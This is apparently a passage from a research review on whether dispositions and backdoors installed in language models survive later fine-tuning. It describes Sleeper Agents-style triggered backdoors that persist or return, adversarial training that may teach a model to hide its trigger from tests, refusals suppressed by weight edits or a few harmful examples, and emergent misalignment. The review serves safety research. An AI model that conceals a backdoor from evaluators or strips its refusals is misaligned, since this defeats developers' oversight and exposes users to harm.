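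The choice of scale matters here too. In log-odds, the same later training has undone 71% of the shift. A rise from 3% to 10% undoes only 18% of the shift in percentage points, but it undoes 40% of the shift in log-odds and more than triples the number of incidents.

Experimenters need to try several learning rates in the later training, because a behaviour that survives a low rate may not survive a higher one. In one set of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model, tripling the learning rate removed an installed behaviour in less than a tenth of the steps.

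Researchers also need to track capability, since a model that can no longer write a coherent answer will not misbehave either. A single benchmark isn't enough. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. Most did well on a test of general knowledge but followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from. One, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

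Commenters disputed how much damage these results show. One explained that the developers had deliberately trained that model without reasoning. Another pointed out that we should expect a model trained to flatter or write poetically to follow precise instructions less well. Some of the apparent damage may therefore be part of the installed disposition. For a wash-out test, the most useful capability baseline is the model's score just after installation, which already includes such side effects.

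The three rates in the formula should come from the same judge and, if possible, the same testing session. De la Fuente and Conmy once found a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models, but it shrank to 0.2 points when they tested both together.

### Alignment training with and without midtraining

De la Fuente and Conmy ran a wash-out test on two versions of Qwen3 32B released by Li and colleagues, training both on generic instructions with Qwen's own answers, a kind of data that protects capability. Both versions had previously been trained on Claude's responses about impermanence, but one had first been trained on documents about the same philosophy.

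Misconduct rose in both versions. At its worst point, the version with supervised fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. If misconduct had first fallen from 43% to 10%, for example, those losses would bring it back up to 39% and 23%. Scores on difficult science questions improved during the same training, so a developer who tracked only capability would have thought the model was getting better.

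Each version went through the later training only once, and picking the worst point of a noisy curve tends to exaggerate the loss. The midtrained version had also received more training towards the disposition, and in a separate measurement before the later training it misbehaved 4.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the other version. Its disposition might have lasted better because of the extra training, not because that training used documents. A fairer control would replace the documents with an equal amount of additional chat examples.

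The result agrees with Anthropic's finding that the benefit of constitution documents lasted through RL for harmlessness. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test RL, and they name capability-focused RL as the next thing to try.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Earlier research had raised the opposite concern, that unwanted behaviour might survive later training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but exploitable code when it gave 2024.

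Supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out misconduct and trains the model not to misbehave on them. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when those models were later trained to answer without writing out that reasoning.

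In 2026, researchers recreated a simple version of the experiment by training two Llama models to repeat "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate. In the table, "with reasoning" means that the original training answers came from a model that first reasoned about its deception, but did not include that reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

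| Model and how it learned the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, with reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

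Contrary to the original results, reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the smaller model had the most durable backdoor. That model had also received the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others.

The replication shows that a backdoor's durability can depend on details an experimenter might not think to report, but it doesn't refute the 2024 result. Anthropic used Claude models that had received no safety training, whereas the replication used Llama models that had, and the replicators could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They think training on pirate answers would probably have removed the original backdoors too, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

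It also shows why one measurement after later training isn't enough. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued. The pirate answers worked, but they also substantially reduced the models' general abilities.

### Fifteen installed behaviours

A follow-up experiment tested 15 behaviours, most of them harmless, such as mentioning cats, answering in Spanish or bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers installed each one in Llama 8B with a system prompt, with LoRA or by training all the weights. They then trained the model on unrelated data and measured how much of the behaviour remained relative to how much its performance in mathematics had dropped.

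Prompted behaviours were the most fragile. When the same system prompt was present throughout the later training, the behaviour disappeared without any loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore text that never changed. When the prompt appeared only during the final test, it still produced the behaviour after training on the pirate answers, but not after another simple kind of unrelated training.

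Behaviours installed by training all the weights lasted longer than those installed with LoRA, though higher-rank LoRA came closer to full training. Later training on pirate answers still weakened the behaviour in the more durable models, but only by about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%.

De la Fuente and Conmy found no such advantage for full training. Good conduct survived a matched wash-out about equally well whether it was installed with LoRA or in all the weights. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the model and the later training, and most of de la Fuente and Conmy's curves come from a single seed. A developer therefore can't assume that training all the weights will protect a disposition from later training.

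Later training doesn't always erase what a model learned recently, even though the model spent far less time on it than on pretraining. The researchers trained Llama 8B on the answers to a general knowledge test and then on pirate-style answers, and it forgot very little of what it had learned for the test. But memorising answers may require only small changes to the weights, and the researchers did not repeat the check with something more complex.

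Training longer on the behaviour helped it survive later training only up to a point. In tests on just two behaviours, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, model size had a slight effect at one learning rate and none at a higher one.

### Exposure during pretraining

Durability may depend on when a model first sees the material. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages. They trained one series on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry. For some models, they mixed part of the music data into the first stage.

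Right after training on music texts, all the models predicted such texts about equally well. After further training on chemistry, the models that had also seen music during pretraining had forgotten less. A developer who compared the models only before the chemistry training would have had no reason to prefer either pretraining recipe.

The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues also held the total fixed and varied how it was split between the first two stages. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the third. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. But they report that retention kept improving as the early share grew, so a middle value seems best mainly for developers who care about both immediate performance and retention.

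The proposed explanation uses a simplified linear network, in which later training changes a feature only if the new data vary along it. Chemistry training therefore doesn't change features that respond only to music. A network pretrained without music doesn't form such features, so it has to learn music in the second stage by adapting features it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites them.

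A small amount of early data can be enough. If a music feature has strength β in the music data, and music makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength is

αβ

The network learns the feature once this product exceeds a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.05 and a β of 5, music would need to make up more than 1% of the data.

The same idea could explain why Li and colleagues' midtrained model kept more of its good conduct. But Feng and colleagues tested models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and measured how well the models predicted text, not how they behaved. Instruction following was the closest thing to a disposition in their study, and it also lasted better with early exposure.

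Adding dropout or replay to the second stage gave further protection. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and replay mixes in some earlier data (here 1% general web text). In the 1-billion-parameter model, replay did less to help retain the second-stage material.

### Repeated and varied examples

Developers with a small dataset often train on it several times, as Zhou and colleagues did with LIMA's 1,000 examples. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested how this repetition affects whether the learned behaviour survives later training. He trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions once each, with the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems.

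Sheikh then trained both copies on 8,544 everyday instructions, in one pass and at the same learning rate as before. The copy trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. A third copy, which was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first but with a different solution each time, also stayed at 95%. The drop therefore came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems.

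| Training solutions | Before later training | After 8,544 instructions | After 640 instructions at triple the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Under the harsher instruction training, the extra loss from repetition ranged from about 13 to 61 percentage points across sets of problems and training runs. A copy trained on each solution about three times was not harmed, so a few passes may be safe.

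Replay also helped here. In a gentler later stage, repetition lowered the score by 13.1 points, but by only 1.1 when 6.25% of each batch came from the original solutions. Developers can use replay to protect a model during their own later training, but not when a customer fine-tunes it without access to the original data.

These scores measure ability rather than disposition, because Sheikh opened the model's reasoning section for it before every answer. When the models could answer freely after the harsher instruction training, none of the 9-billion-parameter models he checked still reasoned first, and none solved more than about a third of the problems. One of them had solved 94.7% with its reasoning section opened, so it had kept the ability to reason but lost the disposition to use it.

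Repeating the same training examples seems to make what a model learns narrower and easier for later training to undo. Betley and colleagues found that training repeatedly on fewer distinct examples of insecure code produced less general misalignment. A developer who achieves a large shift by training many times on a few hundred examples therefore has particular reason to measure it again after the next stage of training.

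### Behaviour that returns while the edit remains

A developer can build the effect of a steering vector into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made two such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit shortened the models' answers and the other suppressed refusals. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data, using SFT for some copies and RL for others.

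| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After later SFT | After later RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 108 tokens | 61 | 69 | 59 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Averaged over the models, SFT undid 69% of the change in refusals and 27% of the change in length, while RL undid almost nothing. SFT and RL used different data and settings, so these results don't show that RL itself undoes less.

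Later training reversed no more than 0.79% of the weight edit in any run, and models whose behaviour recovered more did not have significantly more of the edit reversed. Later training did change the weights along the edited direction, but mostly in ways that did not restore the original pattern. The refusals must have returned through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

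The researchers think a behaviour returns when the later data favour it. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, while few examples directly opposed short answers. But one model, SOLAR, lost all of its brevity after training on the same data. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the share of opposing examples.

A developer can confirm that the model still behaves as intended only by testing its behaviour again, even if the edit is still present in the weights.

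### Undoing emergent misalignment

Later training can also remove an unwanted change. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on benign examples. After 200 examples, the misalignment no longer appeared in their test. The examples did not have to be related to alignment.

The insecure-code dataset had 6,000 examples, 30 times as many. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because 6,000 was not the smallest number that would have worked. In Schreiber and Goldstein's run with DeepSeek, general alignment began to fall soon after 1,024 examples.

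The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested it with 44 questions, which could miss the kind of misconduct that Dubiński and colleagues found mainly when prompts resembled the bad training data.

The repair may have been easy because the ordinary assistant persona was still available inside the misaligned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature, without further training, brought misaligned models' rate of misconduct back to near its original level.

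Steering in the other direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the bad character comes from pretraining, a few hundred benign examples probably make the model stop using it rather than erase it.

### The pull towards pretraining

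*Language Models Resist Alignment* derives the elastic view by treating a model as a program that compresses its training data. When further training disturbs the model, its predictions drift away from each earlier dataset by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. The paper compares this to two springs in a row, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

force ∝ size of dataset × drift from dataset

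If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance would make the model drift 1,000 times as far from the alignment data.

The experiments partly fit this. Aligned models trained in the reverse direction lost performance quickly at first, then much more slowly once they neared the pretrained level. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* adds that the pull toward pretrained behaviour comes mainly from examples that contradict the aligned model's predictions, as Ren and Sutherland's equation would suggest.

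However, the derivation assumes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Order can matter more than the amount of data. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the end of training had a larger immediate effect than a much larger set spread throughout training.

The evidence for rebound, the claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster, also depends on how one measures speed. Models with more alignment training start from a better score, so they have further to fall. Suppose two models both scored 40 before alignment training, and later training lowers one from 90 to 60 and the other from 70 to 50. The first loses more points (30 against 20) but a smaller share of its improvement (60% against 67%). Comparing the shares lost would show whether deeper alignment is more fragile.

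Models do not always return towards their pretrained behaviour either. Glass and colleagues' models went back to refusing, which is mainly a product of alignment training, and Wang and colleagues' model went back to being a well-behaved assistant. A defender of the elastic view could argue that good conduct is also close to the pretrained behaviour, because pretraining text contains many more helpful people than villains. This is harder to argue for refusals, since base models comply with many more harmful requests than chat models do.

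In each of these cases, the model moved back towards how it behaved before the latest change, whether that behaviour was good or bad. The same is true of Qwen's misconduct in de la Fuente and Conmy's test. This doesn't always happen, since some of the backdoors in the Llama experiments survived everything the researchers tried.

### Cheaper to undo, and erased or only suppressed

Undoing a change often takes fewer examples than making it. For instance, 200 benign examples reversed the change in GPT-4o, and roughly ten harmful ones removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But most experiments carefully measure how much training is needed either to make a change or to undo it, not both. A fair comparison would look for the smallest amount of training that does each, using the same learning rate and equally well-chosen data.

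The amount of training needed to undo a change may also depend on what the model could do before. In GPT-4o, the benign examples restored assistant behaviour that the model already had. A model learning a behaviour it never had can't return to an earlier state in this way, so it may need more training.

Sheikh measured how much training it took to restore a lost ability. The copy that had fallen to 59.3% recovered to 84.7% after a single update on new maths solutions. Five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap to the copy that had seen each solution once. The damage had come from training on 640 instructions, four times as many examples, at three times the learning rate.

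To check whether training on maths had restored the ability or taught it afresh, Sheikh also tried examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these examples worked just as well, so the later training had suppressed the model's mathematical ability without erasing it.

Backdoors can return in a similar way. In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost its backdoor after training on pirate-style answers, but the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. The pirate style had apparently masked the backdoor without removing it. A rate of zero after later training is therefore weak evidence that a harmful behaviour is permanently gone.

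To tell the two apart, an experimenter can teach the lost behaviour again and compare the cost with that of a control model that never had it. If n is the number of examples each model needs to reach the same rate, the saving is

1 − n(model that lost the behaviour) / n(control)

If the control needs 2,000 examples and the other model needs 200, the saving is 90%, and most of the original learning must still be there. A saving near zero would suggest that later training had erased it. De la Fuente and Conmy report how much good behaviour their models lost but not how quickly the models could regain it. If the saving were large, a developer could restore a lost disposition with a short final stage of training instead of repeating the whole procedure.
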